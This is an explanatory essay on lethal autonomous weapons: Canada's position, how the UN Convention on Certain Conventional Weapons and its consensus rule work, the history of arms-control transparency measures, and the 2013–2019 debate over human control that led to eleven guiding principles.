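# Human Control over Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Canada's Position and the UN Debate on Transparency and Confidence-Building

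## What autonomous weapons are and how the UN weapons convention works

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Once people have built, deployed and activated it, it can kill without further human action. Since 2014, governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Governments still dispute the exact definition of LAWS, and no treaty deals specifically with them. The general law of armed conflict applies to these weapons, but governments disagree about whether it is enough.

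The Government of Canada's *A new Canadian approach to defence*, a chapter of its 2017 defence policy, states the country's position in one sentence, which commits the armed forces to "maintaining appropriate human involvement" whenever they use a capability that can exert lethal force. Part of the problem with this wording is that it is vague enough for few governments to object to it. It does not specify whether a person must approve every shot or may approve a class of target and leave the weapon to find examples hours later. Other governments also cannot learn from it what Canadian lawyers and engineers check before such a weapon enters service.

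The same two questions are unresolved in the wider debate. The first is how much human involvement the lawful use of autonomous weapons requires. The second is whether states can reduce the dangers by telling each other about their weapons, their legal reviews and their rules, which diplomats call transparency and confidence-building.

### Who does what in an attack

The three verbs in the definition describe steps of an attack. Identifying means working out what an object is, for example that a blip is a missile or a shape is a tank. Selecting means choosing that object as the target. Engaging means using force against it. A person or a machine can perform each step, and weapons already in service divide the steps between people and machines in quite different ways.

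A remotely piloted drone has a crew on the ground, which may be a continent away but performs every step of an attack. The crew watches the video, decides what it is looking at, chooses the target and releases the missile. People often confuse these drones with autonomous weapons because nobody is on board.

A warship's defensive gun is close to the opposite case. The American-made Phalanx, which Canadian frigates carry, has a radar and a computer that track incoming objects and compare their speed and course with preset criteria. In automatic mode, the gun fires at whatever matches. An anti-ship missile may leave only seconds between detection and impact, too few for a sailor to judge each object, so the sailor only turns the mode on, watches, and turns it off again. The definition above, read literally, covers this gun, which navies have relied on for decades, and that helps explain why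 governments disagree over the wording.

A loitering munition is an explosive drone that circles over an area until it has a target to dive into. With many models, an operator watches through the drone's camera and picks the target. Israel's Harpy, built to destroy air defences, instead searches for radar signals and dives on a source that fits its programming, without further human instruction.

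A targeting-support program sorts through drone footage, intercepted signals and satellite pictures and produces a list of suggested targets. An officer approves or rejects each one, and somebody then sends an aircraft or fires a shell. The program is not a weapon, and it falls outside the usual definition of LAWS because a person approves each target before the strike. How much that person contributes depends on how long they have to review each suggestion and what other information they can see.

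| System | Who or what identifies | Who or what selects | Who or what engages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Crew, from video | Crew | Crew |
| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode | Radar and computer | Computer, by preset criteria | Gun, unless a sailor stops it |
| Loitering munition with an operator | Operator, from video | Operator | Munition, on the operator's command |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Sensor and software | Software | Munition |
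| Targeting-support program | Software, with analysts checking | Officer, from the software's list | A separate weapon, on an officer's order |

The number of steps a weapon automates is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The ship's gun automates all of them, but it works in short bursts, close to the ship, against objects that fly like missiles, and a sailor is nearby to switch it off. A radar-seeking munition automates the same steps over a much wider area and a longer time. The person who launched it may not know which radar it will hit or who will be near that radar.

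### The rules an attack must meet

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, applies to the use of any weapon. Its basic rules on attacks are distinction, proportionality and precautions. The CCW's protocol on landmines states all three concisely, and its text appears in the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) edition of the treaty, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). Mines are comparable to autonomous weapons because they also go off without anyone choosing the victim.

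Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Software that recognises only the outline of a lorry cannot tell an army lorry full of shells, which is a military objective, from a lorry of the same model full of onions, which is not. When it is unclear whether a house, school or place of worship is a military objective, the mines protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian.

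Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. The attacker must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander could justify damaging an empty shop to destroy the ammunition store next door, but flattening an occupied block of flats to kill one sentry on the roof would break the rule. Most real cases lie between these examples, and there is no formula for them because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit.

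Precautions are the steps an attacker can feasibly take to spare civilians, which the protocol defines as those that are "practicable or practically possible" at the time. For example, an attacker targeting an ammunition store beside a market should wait until the stalls close if that is feasible.

These judgements depend on facts that change by the hour. A drone crew can check them again just before firing, but a commander who launches a weapon that selects its own target has to make the judgements before anyone has found the target. The commander can keep them sound only by limiting where the weapon goes, how long it operates, and what it may attack.

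The Government of Canada's *Commentary by Canada on the operationalization of the Guiding Principles* (2022) discusses principles that the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019. It states that humans, not machines, bear responsibility for the use of force. It lists target selection and weapons release, along with procurement, testing and training, as examples of processes in which people should exercise judgement, so it does not settle whether a person must select each individual target. It also allows that high levels of autonomy might in some cases make force more precise. This is a serious argument for autonomy, because tired gunners also misidentify targets, and a weapon that reliably hits the army lorry and misses the house serves the rule of distinction.

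The law also requires states to review new weapons long before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so lawyers may review it at the design stage and again when the armed forces are about to buy it. The Government of Canada says its reviewers examine what the designers intended, how they developed the system and how it performed in tests. To reduce a risk, the armed forces may change the system or adopt particular procedures for using it.

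The words "some or all" mean that reviewers can restrict a weapon's use instead of rejecting it. Suppose that a loitering munition recognises tanks reliably in open desert, but in trials on farmland mistakes one tractor in twenty for a tank. The reviewers can clear it for the desert and bar it from farmland, but the officer who plans the mission must then be told about the restriction.

Each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the result, so other governments have to take the outcome on trust. Canada's officials saw merit in exploring ways for states to share information about how they carry out these reviews. This is one issue on which the debates about human control and confidence-building overlap.

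### How the CCW works

States adopted the CCW in October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. The main treaty, or framework convention, covers who may join, when the rules apply and how to add new ones. Restrictions on particular weapons are in separate protocols. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left by wars.

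A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols and is bound only by those it accepts. In July 2023, 119 of the CCW's 126 parties had accepted the first protocol and 97 had accepted the fifth. People who want a ban on autonomous weapons usually cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent, because states prohibited the lasers before anyone had used them. The parties have not added a protocol since 2003.

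The parties normally meet every year, and about every five years they hold a review conference, which looks at the whole treaty and can consider new protocols. Expert groups do the detailed work between meetings. The one for autonomous weapons is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it is open to all CCW parties, states outside the treaty, and international and non-governmental organisations.

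The GGE cannot make law. The parties give it a mandate, it meets for an agreed number of days, and it reports back to the parties, who decide what to do next. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) on that year's meeting of the parties sets out the group's mandate for 2024 to 2026. The parties asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else. The group was to meet for ten days a year and report to the Seventh Review Conference, which the parties later set for November 2026.

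It adopted that report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). An earlier round of talks, which began in 2020, ended in April 2021 with a chair's summary instead of an agreed substantive report, according to Digital Watch. Such a summary can describe what delegations discussed, but it doesn't commit them to anything.

### Why one state can stop a decision

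The CCW's parties decide by consensus, meaning that a proposal passes if no party formally objects. This requirement rests largely on long practice and on one phrase in Article 8 of the framework convention. Under that article, a majority of the parties, and never fewer than eighteen, can have a conference called to consider a new protocol. The conference then adopts any protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which the negotiators of 1980 had adopted by consensus. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) contain no voting threshold for decisions either and refer back to Article 8. The GGE's mandate, however, does state the consensus requirement outright.

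In August 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. The CCW has 128 parties, so 65 make a majority. If all 66 asked for a conference under Article 8, they could have one, but a single objection could still prevent it from adopting anything.

Consensus gives an objecting state more power than it needs to protect its own freedom of action. A protocol enters into force once twenty states have accepted it, and no state has to accept one, so a government that dislikes the rules could stay out. Under consensus, it can also block them for every other state within the CCW. States can still negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

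In their commentary, Canadian officials gave the standard reason for tolerating this: the CCW is the appropriate forum because its members include major military powers. Rules that those powers accept would apply to the armed forces most able to field autonomous weapons, while a treaty without them might bind mainly states that had no plans to build any.

A state can obstruct talks before there is a protocol to oppose, because every meeting must first agree on its agenda and rules of procedure by consensus. Several recent disputes have concerned observers, a category that includes non-party states, UN bodies, the ICRC and, in practice, campaign groups. Under the 2006 United Nations draft rules, non-governmental organisations may attend public meetings and submit papers, and may speak if the presiding officer invites them and the meeting approves. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal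 Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, describes how, that November, Russia agreed to confirm the rules only if the meeting restricted observers, so the parties continued informally.

The year before, they had failed to confirm the rules, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. The group reported that delegations at the 2022 meeting argued for hours over whether to include the number of an old document. It wants a treaty and wants the talks moved to another forum, so its criticism may be somewhat overstated. But the official record also shows that the process is in trouble. According to the United Nations report, three regional groups told the secretariat in September 2025 that they had no candidate to chair the annual meeting. The parties then cut the meeting to one day with no general debate.

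Procedural disputes do not always prevent agreement on substance. The 2023 meeting could not confirm its rules but still agreed on the GGE's mandate, presumably because no government objected to more talks. The review conference of November 2026 faced a harder choice, with many governments pressing for negotiations on a binding treaty. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia blocked adoption of the agenda on the opening day, 16 November, in a dispute over observers' rights, before the parties had reached the item on the GGE's report.

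## 1972 to 2013: how information-sharing worked in earlier arms control

Governments that cannot agree to give up a weapon can sometimes still agree to share information about it. *On the Merits of Certain Draft Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (2009), a Canadian working paper on space security, says that states often turn to such measures when they lack the consensus to negotiate a treaty. The CCW's parties are in much the same position over LAWS, and they can learn from several decades of experience with other weapons.

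### Why telling a rival about your forces can help

Suppose a government sees a neighbour moving tank divisions towards the border. For the first few weeks, an exercise and an invasion look alike. The government could lose the war if it mistakes an invasion for an exercise, so the cautious response is to assume the worst and mobilise. The neighbour, which may only have planned an exercise, now sees troops massing across the border and has the same problem. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

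Information can break the cycle, but only if an aggressor would find it hard to give. In an invented example, the government puts the chance of an attack at 20%. States holding a real exercise announce it and admit observers nine times in ten, while states preparing an attack do so one time in ten, because observers might notice the live ammunition and field hospitals. By Bayes' theorem, a government that receives notice and an invitation should lower its estimate to (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 3%. If it receives neither, it should raise the estimate to about 69%. If attackers could give the same assurances as easily as everyone else, the estimate would stay at 20% either way.

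Four terms in arms control overlap. Transparency means supplying information, such as how many tanks a country owns. Confidence-building is wider and includes rules of behaviour and contact channels, such as a telephone line between two headquarters. Verification means checking whether a state has kept an obligation, and arms limitation restricts the weapons themselves, for example by capping the number of tanks. Project Ploughshares (2022), a Canadian peace research group, treats norms, restrictions, compliance and confidence-building as parts of a single regime. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report on biological weapons talks, notes that many analysts place confidence-building and verification on a continuum, with informal arrangements at one end and legally binding ones at the other.

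### Incidents at sea, 1972

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range. The Federation of American Scientists describes ships bumping, aircraft passing near one another, and both making threatening movements. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions to reach agreement, because they treated the matter as practical and kept it away from political attention.

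The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 sets rules for how captains behave, but does not limit the number of ships or require either side to list them. Captains must avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, avoid manoeuvres in heavy traffic and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance. They may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Each navy also warns mariners of dangerous activities, normally three to five days ahead. The two sides exchange information on incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review them.

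The agreement needed no inspectors because a crew would know if another ship had rammed theirs. The annual meeting also let officers complain directly to their counterparts without starting a diplomatic crisis. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) recounts how the arrangement lasted through good and bad relations. American and Russian delegations marked its fortieth anniversary together in 2012, but with Russia at war in Ukraine, nobody expected a joint celebration of the fiftieth.

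It is hard to say how many collisions the agreement prevented, because both navies had other reasons to be more careful. The agreement also couldn't stop a collision that one side wanted. In February 1988, Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters Moscow claimed as its own, because it disputed their right of passage there. The model still appealed to other navies, and Canada signed its own agreement with the Soviet Union in 1989.

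### Troops in Europe, 1975 to 2011

On land, states mainly feared a surprise attack under cover of a military exercise. The OSCE, the European security organisation responsible for the Vienna Document, traces the document to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 and a conference in Stockholm in 1986. Each stage required states to announce smaller exercises than before or to let foreigners see more of them.

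| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, from 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before an exercise | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Troops that trigger notice | More than 25,000 | 13,000 | 9,000 |
| Troops that trigger an invitation to observers | Invitation optional | 17,000 | 13,000 |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal | The same, plus visits to check declared units |

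The important change in the Stockholm rules was the right to inspect. A state that announced one thing and did another now ran some risk that foreign officers would see it. A state that doubted another state's account could send up to four inspectors. The other state had to admit them within 36 hours of the request, and they then had 48 hours to inspect. American officers used this right at a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987.

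The Vienna Document added a yearly exchange of data on forces. One version, reproduced by CVCE (2005), a Luxembourg archive on European integration, covers tanks, helicopters and artillery pieces. It also covers "look-alikes", vehicles that resemble armoured personnel carriers, because an inspector might otherwise confuse the two. States must report a planned increase of more than 1,000 troops in an active combat unit if the increase will last more than 21 days.

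In July 2011, the diplomat who coordinated work on the Vienna Document called it "a success story" with a high level of implementation, in an article for IFSH, a Hamburg peace research institute. This was an insider's view, but only insiders saw the inspection reports. The rules had a well-known gap, however, because the requirement to give 42 days' notice does not apply when a commander orders troops out without warning them. Both Russia and Western states later made more use of such snap exercises. Shakirov (2019), in *The Future of the Vienna Document*, describes growing Western calls to modernise the text and suggests, among other things, discussing whether drones could replace crewed aircraft for surveying exercises.

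In February 2022, Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activities to ask Russia about the forces gathering near Ukraine's borders. Russia did not explain them and invaded within two weeks. The procedure could not have prevented the war, because it exists to correct mistaken fears and Ukraine's fears were correct. Russia's silence was still informative, for the reason the arithmetic above suggests.

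### Biological declarations, from 1987

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned an entire category of weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. A laboratory that studies anthrax for a vaccine also looks much like one that studies it for a weapon. In 1986 the parties therefore agreed to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions".

Each return is due by 15 April and covers the previous calendar year. It describes high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, policy on publishing research, relevant laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), by the convention's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, records 17 returns in 1987, 52 in 1996 and 35 in 2003. The number then rose, first reaching half of the parties in 2021.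 According to CBW Events, states filed 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024. The unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) reports that 108 of the 189 parties had filed by 12 September 2025.

Nobody checks whether the returns are true, and the secretariat has no mandate to analyse their content. Until 2006 the UN bound them into a volume that typically ran to over 1,000 pages in a mixture of six languages, and sent it to the parties' missions. The BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The first day* (2013) describes a meeting in August 2013 at which South Africa said it had never checked another country's return or received a question about its own. The United States asked, in effect, how returns that few people read could build confidence. About the only point everyone accepted was that the returns were no substitute for verification.

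The Soviet Union is the worst case. The secretariat's table shows a return from Moscow every year from 1987, but in the first of those years the Soviet Union was running a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged in 1992. A complete set of returns is therefore little evidence of compliance when nobody has the right to visit the laboratories.

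Canada has also filed every year, and it made some effort to repair the system. Canada's *Proposals to strengthen the existing confidence-building measure submission and review process* (2010) identified five faults. Returns were available only in the language they were filed in. A state could tick "Nothing New to Declare", so readers had to search for the year it had last declared something, and returns from before 2007 were not on the secure website. Many returns were not public. A government with a question about another's return had no established procedure for asking it, other than approaching that government directly. The forms were hard to complete, especially the first time.

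As remedies, Canada offered money for translations and training workshops, and promised to publish its own returns from 2011. It wanted states either to repeat old information in full or to use software that carried it forward automatically. It also proposed that the secretariat pass questions between governments. Canada returned to the subject at the 2011 review conference and in *Improving participation in the Confidence-Building Measure system* (2013), a three-page paper for the August meeting. That December it co-sponsored a "step-by-step approach" with Australia, Japan and others, under which states file whichever forms they can and complete the rest later, without penalty for an imperfect start.

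Some of this happened. The secretariat introduced an electronic platform, which states have used since 2019, and ran training sessions with money from Canada and other donors. But in its 2022 history, the BWC Implementation Support Unit reported that there was still no budget for translation and that states still used the "nothing new" box inconsistently. Only 35 to 40% of the returns from 2017 to 2021 were public.

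Canada's diagnosis was sound, but nearly all of it concerned whether governments could fill in and read the returns rather than whether the returns were true. A way to ask questions about the returns might embarrass a government that had filed a careless one, but it would not have detected the Soviet programme. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues later found many of the same weaknesses, including low participation, little analysis and restricted access, along with doubts about accuracy.

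### The arms register, from 1992

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after the Gulf War had drawn attention to how many weapons Iraq had bought. Governments voluntarily report each year how many major weapons they exported and imported, in seven categories that include tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles. They may also add information about their own holdings and production.

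The Register allows a crude check, because both the exporter and the importer should report each sale. Inter Press Service's *U.N. Prepares for Overhaul of Arms Trade Reporting* (2014) pointed out that exporters declared 760 battle tanks for 2012, while importers declared only 446. The gap may reflect missing reports rather than false ones, since importers, particularly in the Middle East and Africa, are less willing to report than exporters. But the UN has no inspectors to investigate the difference of 314 tanks.

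Participation in the Register rose and then fell sharply, while the number of biological returns increased slowly. The table's counts come from the BWC secretariat, from SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, and from the Arms Control Association's *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers*. The table lists biological returns by the year states filed them and Register reports by the year they covered.

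| Year | Biological returns | Register reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | Register did not exist |
| 2003 | 35 | Over 100 |
| 2006 | 58 | Over 100 |
| 2015 | 73 | 44 |
| 2016 | 83 | 34 |
| 2021 | 92 | 41 (by September 2022) |

Late reports can raise these totals, so the latest figure for any year tends to understate participation. But the decline is too large for late reporting alone to explain. A United Nations expert review welcomed increased participation in 2003. In 2016, another United Nations review expressed serious concern about a fall since 2008.

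The Register probably lost less information than the number of missing reports suggests. Many of those reports would have been "nil returns", in which a government says that it bought and sold nothing. The largest exporters have kept reporting fairly consistently, and UNODA estimates that the Register captures about 90% of transfers. The more serious gap is in regions with tension and conflict, where SIPRI (2019) found participation especially low and where the information would be most useful. Missing reports are also hard to interpret, because a state that sends none may have bought nothing or may be hiding a purchase.

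### What made the difference

The measures for ships and troops covered things that outsiders could see, such as tank divisions. A freezer of bacteria is easier to hide from an inspector and easy to explain away. The software that makes a weapon autonomous is even harder to see from outside. Canada had considered the problem of what outsiders can observe in its 2009 space paper, where it proposed defining a weapon "test" as one that other states could observe with their own monitoring equipment, so that nobody would have to rely on a government's account of what its device was for.

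Reciprocity also mattered. A Soviet general who let in American inspectors knew that Soviet officers could inspect NATO exercises on the same terms. The Register is much less reciprocal, because an importer that reports its missiles gives a hostile neighbour useful information, and the neighbour can choose to report nothing in return.

The third condition was a routine channel for raising concerns. A complaint about a reckless captain was ordinary business at the annual naval meeting. In the biological system, a government had to raise a question through its own diplomatic contacts, where it could easily sound like an accusation. South Africa's experience suggests that few governments did so.

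### Substitute for limits, or preparation for them?

Critics of such measures worry that they take the place of real restrictions. A government that wants to keep a weapon can offer to share information about it, get credit for being responsible, and keep diplomats busy for years. CBW Events reports that some of the BWC's parties regard voluntary transparency as a distraction from formal verification, while others see it as a way to test ideas that verification might later use.

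Canada has long taken the more hopeful view that political commitments can lead to binding treaties. Its favourite example is the declaration of principles on outer space that the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1963, which closely anticipated the text of the binding Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Global Affairs Canada (2025) repeated this argument in October 2025, also citing resolutions from 1961 and 1962. European experience gives the argument some support. The Stockholm inspections began shortly before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1990 treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, both of which allowed far more intrusive checks.

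This evidence is weaker than it looks. In each case the major powers had come to want a treaty, so the softer measure may have been a step toward a goal they had already chosen. Where they did not want a treaty, information-sharing has not changed their minds. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen the BWC stopped in 2001. The convention still has no formal verification. On space security, *Dark Forces Awaken* (2017) described a UN expert group's 2013 report on confidence-building as a diplomatic high point, followed by developments that threatened to reverse the trend. When Canada joined an American pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, it noted that it had been calling for a ban on anti-satellite weapons for forty years.

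It is no easier to prove the opposite, that the softer measures caused these failures. The biological declarations did not replace a ban, because the ban already existed. They took the place of the verification it should have had, and it is doubtful that abolishing them would have produced inspectors. The choice between binding and voluntary measures may also depend on the threat. VCDNP's *A Results Oriented and Form Flexible Approach to PAROS* (2026), a paper on preventing an arms race in space, suggests that states might prefer binding rules for some threats and voluntary ones for others, and might find a binding rule against jamming satellite signals too hard to verify.

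Despite its slogan about first steps, Canada's 2009 paper also warned that a badly drafted non-binding measure could do harm. The European Union had proposed a voluntary code under which states would not destroy objects in space, except to reduce debris or for safety. Canada objected that these exceptions could let states develop anti-satellite weapons. It also thought some states would reject a code that had no exception for national security. Some also argued that a draft treaty from Russia and China would not have prohibited China's 2007 test, in which China destroyed one of its own satellites.

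Canada suggested three rules instead: no testing or using weapons to damage or destroy satellites, no placing weapons in space, and no testing or using satellites as weapons. It wrote the first rule with alternatives in brackets, "shall" or "should" and "Treaty" or "Code of Conduct", so governments could adopt it in either form. It advised drafting the hard guarantees first and issuing them as a voluntary declaration. On this view, a voluntary measure prepares the way for a treaty if it already contains the rule the treaty would make binding, which a yearly list of laboratories or tank sales does not.

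## 2013 to 2019: from the first talks to eleven guiding principles

When diplomats first took up autonomous weapons in 2013, the United States already had a written rule for its own forces. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which took effect on 21 November that year, requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls the phrase a centrepiece of the American position at the UN. British campaigners soon coined an alternative, "meaningful human control", and the two phrases have competed ever since.

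### What the American directive allows

The directive defines autonomous weapons much as the UN debate does. It distinguishes them from semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has chosen, although their software may find and rank potential targets and time the shot.

Ordinary procurement rules cover semi-autonomous weapons. They also cover jammers and similar non-lethal systems that act against equipment, and supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. These supervised weapons may not select people as targets. Anything else needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive this process, except for the legal review.

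The directive therefore bans nothing outright. A drone that hunts for soldiers on its own would need three signatures, or a waiver. Yet *New US policy*, from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, described the directive as requiring that a human always be "in-the-loop", a phrase it does not contain. The analysis in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, from ICRAC, a group of academics who favour a ban, was more perceptive. Critics had argued that robots could not tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian harm. The directive gives those tasks to commanders and operators, so a weapon's inability to perform them is no longer enough to rule it out.

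### From Geneva's human rights council to its weapons convention

British policy at the time was confused. In a 2011 doctrine note, the defence ministry wrote that it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law. In March 2013, however, a defence minister promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), published the following month by the British organisation Article 36, pointed out the mismatch. The organisation, named after the rule on weapons reviews, wanted the government to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and to explain what that meant.

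Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought the subject to governments. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) took the arguments for the weapons seriously. He wrote that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic. They could hold their fire until someone shot at them, which is hard for a frightened soldier, and they could leave a digital record of what they did. But they might not recognise that a soldier was surrendering, or might mistake a civilian holding a large piece of metal for a fighter in plain clothes. Heyns expected that they could comply with the law in some settings but not in others.

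Heyns also worried about who would answer for a wrongful killing. The law holds commanders responsible for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known it was coming, but a commander may not understand a robot's software well enough to foresee what it will do. Many people contribute to the software and hardware, and perhaps none of them understands the whole. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but usually in a foreign country and at a cost few could afford. Heyns concluded that using a weapon would be unlawful if nobody could be responsible for its effects.

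His deepest objection was that it may be wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill anyone, including an enemy soldier. If so, no degree of accuracy could justify the weapon, even if engineers solved all of these problems.

Heyns asked states to suspend the testing, production and use of such weapons until they had agreed on an international framework, but he did not propose a ban. He wanted a panel of experts to report within a year. He also urged states to be open about how they review new weapons, even if they kept the results secret, because a weapons review is a matter of "internal introspection, not external inspection".

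A coalition led by nine organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London on 23 April 2013, according to the campaign's *Consensus* (2013). On 30 May, governments debated Heyns's report at the UN Human Rights Council. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) describes this as the first time states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum.

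Later that year, the CCW's parties told their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch. The change of forum narrowed the subject because the CCW deals with weapons in armed conflict, while Heyns had also been concerned about police robots and killings outside war. The change also made the talks subject to the CCW's consensus rule.

The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and reported to the CCW's annual meetings. At the review conference in December 2016, Mines Action Canada, a co-founder of the campaign, argued for a formal group. It warned that the chance to prevent harm would pass if governments waited until everyone understood every aspect of the issue. The conference created such a group, the GGE.

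### Control, judgement and critical functions

Article 36 (2016) started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force without human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding why, isn't really in control either. To have control, it argued, a person needs predictable technology, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, time to judge and intervene, and a system that holds people to account. On this view, a person has less control when the weapon searches a larger area or operates for longer.

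The words "over individual attacks" are important because the law requires a commander to assess each attack but does not fix how large an attack may be. One attack can reasonably include several tanks in the same field. If a commander could also count a week of drone patrols across a province as one attack, a single legal judgement would cover every strike that week. Article 36 feared that autonomy would gradually broaden the concept of an attack, and that weapons reviewers would not notice because they would be using the broader concept too.

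The American standard relies more on preparation. Engineers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and again after changing the software. Operators need training and an interface they can easily understand. The directive does not require anyone to watch each weapon in real time.

The ICRC concentrated on what it calls the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. A drone that takes off and navigates by itself raises few of the concerns in this debate if a person still chooses what it hits. In the definition quoted by the Canadian Bar Association, "select" includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking, and "attack" includes damaging or destroying. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) noted that the American and ICRC definitions of an autonomous weapon are almost identical. The United States and its critics were therefore mostly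 discussing the same machines, but they disagreed about what part people must play in their use.

A list of critical functions shows where to look for human control but not how much is required. In a working paper, the ICRC (2019) emphasized predictability and reliability, and warned against relying on a supervisor who can step in. People tend to trust a machine's output too readily and lose track of what is happening around the weapon, and the machine can become a "moral buffer" that makes them feel less responsible.

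| Standard | Before activation | While the weapon operates | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36: meaningful human control | Predictable technology; an informed person judges the attack and starts it | A chance to intervene in time, above all in long operations; a new human judgement for each new attack | Commanders answer for the outcome, as do those who produce and maintain the system |
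| US Department of Defense: appropriate human judgment | Testing, legal review and training | The weapon finishes within the time its commander intended, or else breaks off or seeks operator input; operators can switch functions off | New tests after software changes, but no set review of each attack |
| ICRC: critical functions | Predictable and reliable selection and attack | Supervision helps but may fail | No separate requirement in the concept itself |

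### Why both adjectives drew complaints

Critics of "meaningful human control" said that nobody knew what "meaningful" meant. Article 36 replied that the word was meant to start a negotiation about the details, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would have been just as vague. This is a fair defence of the adjective, but it is also unclear what humans are supposed to control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), observed that people had begun to drop "over individual attacks" from the phrase. Without those words, it could mean control over the weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack, and an operator can have one kind of control without another. For example, an operator who can recall a loitering munition at any time has some control over the weapon, but may not know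 what it is about to hit.

"Appropriate" has the opposite problem. The standard sensibly varies with circumstances, since a sailor facing an incoming missile has less time to decide than a drone crew with an hour to spare. But the directive contains no test that would let an outsider call a given level of judgement inappropriate, and the department that wants the weapon also decides how much judgement is enough. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the wording when it revised the directive and missing a chance to clear up the ambiguity.

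Arguing about people instead of machines still had an advantage. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a standard of human control lets governments avoid the intractable question of where automation ends and autonomy begins. A rule about what commanders must know and do could apply to both a ship's gun and a future swarm of drones.

### Ten principles, then eleven

In April 2018, 84 countries attended the GGE's second meeting. Wareham (2018), in the campaign's *Report on Activities*, optimistically described "significant convergence" on the urgent need to negotiate new law. ICT4Peace (2018), a Swiss foundation, reported that the August session ran eight hours over time and ended with the GGE rejecting both a treaty and a political declaration. The group did produce ten "possible guiding principles", listed in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the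 Group of Governmental Experts* (2018).

In 2019 the GGE added an eleventh guiding principle and dropped the word "possible". The CCW's parties endorsed all eleven that November, and the full text is in the United Nations report on their meeting.

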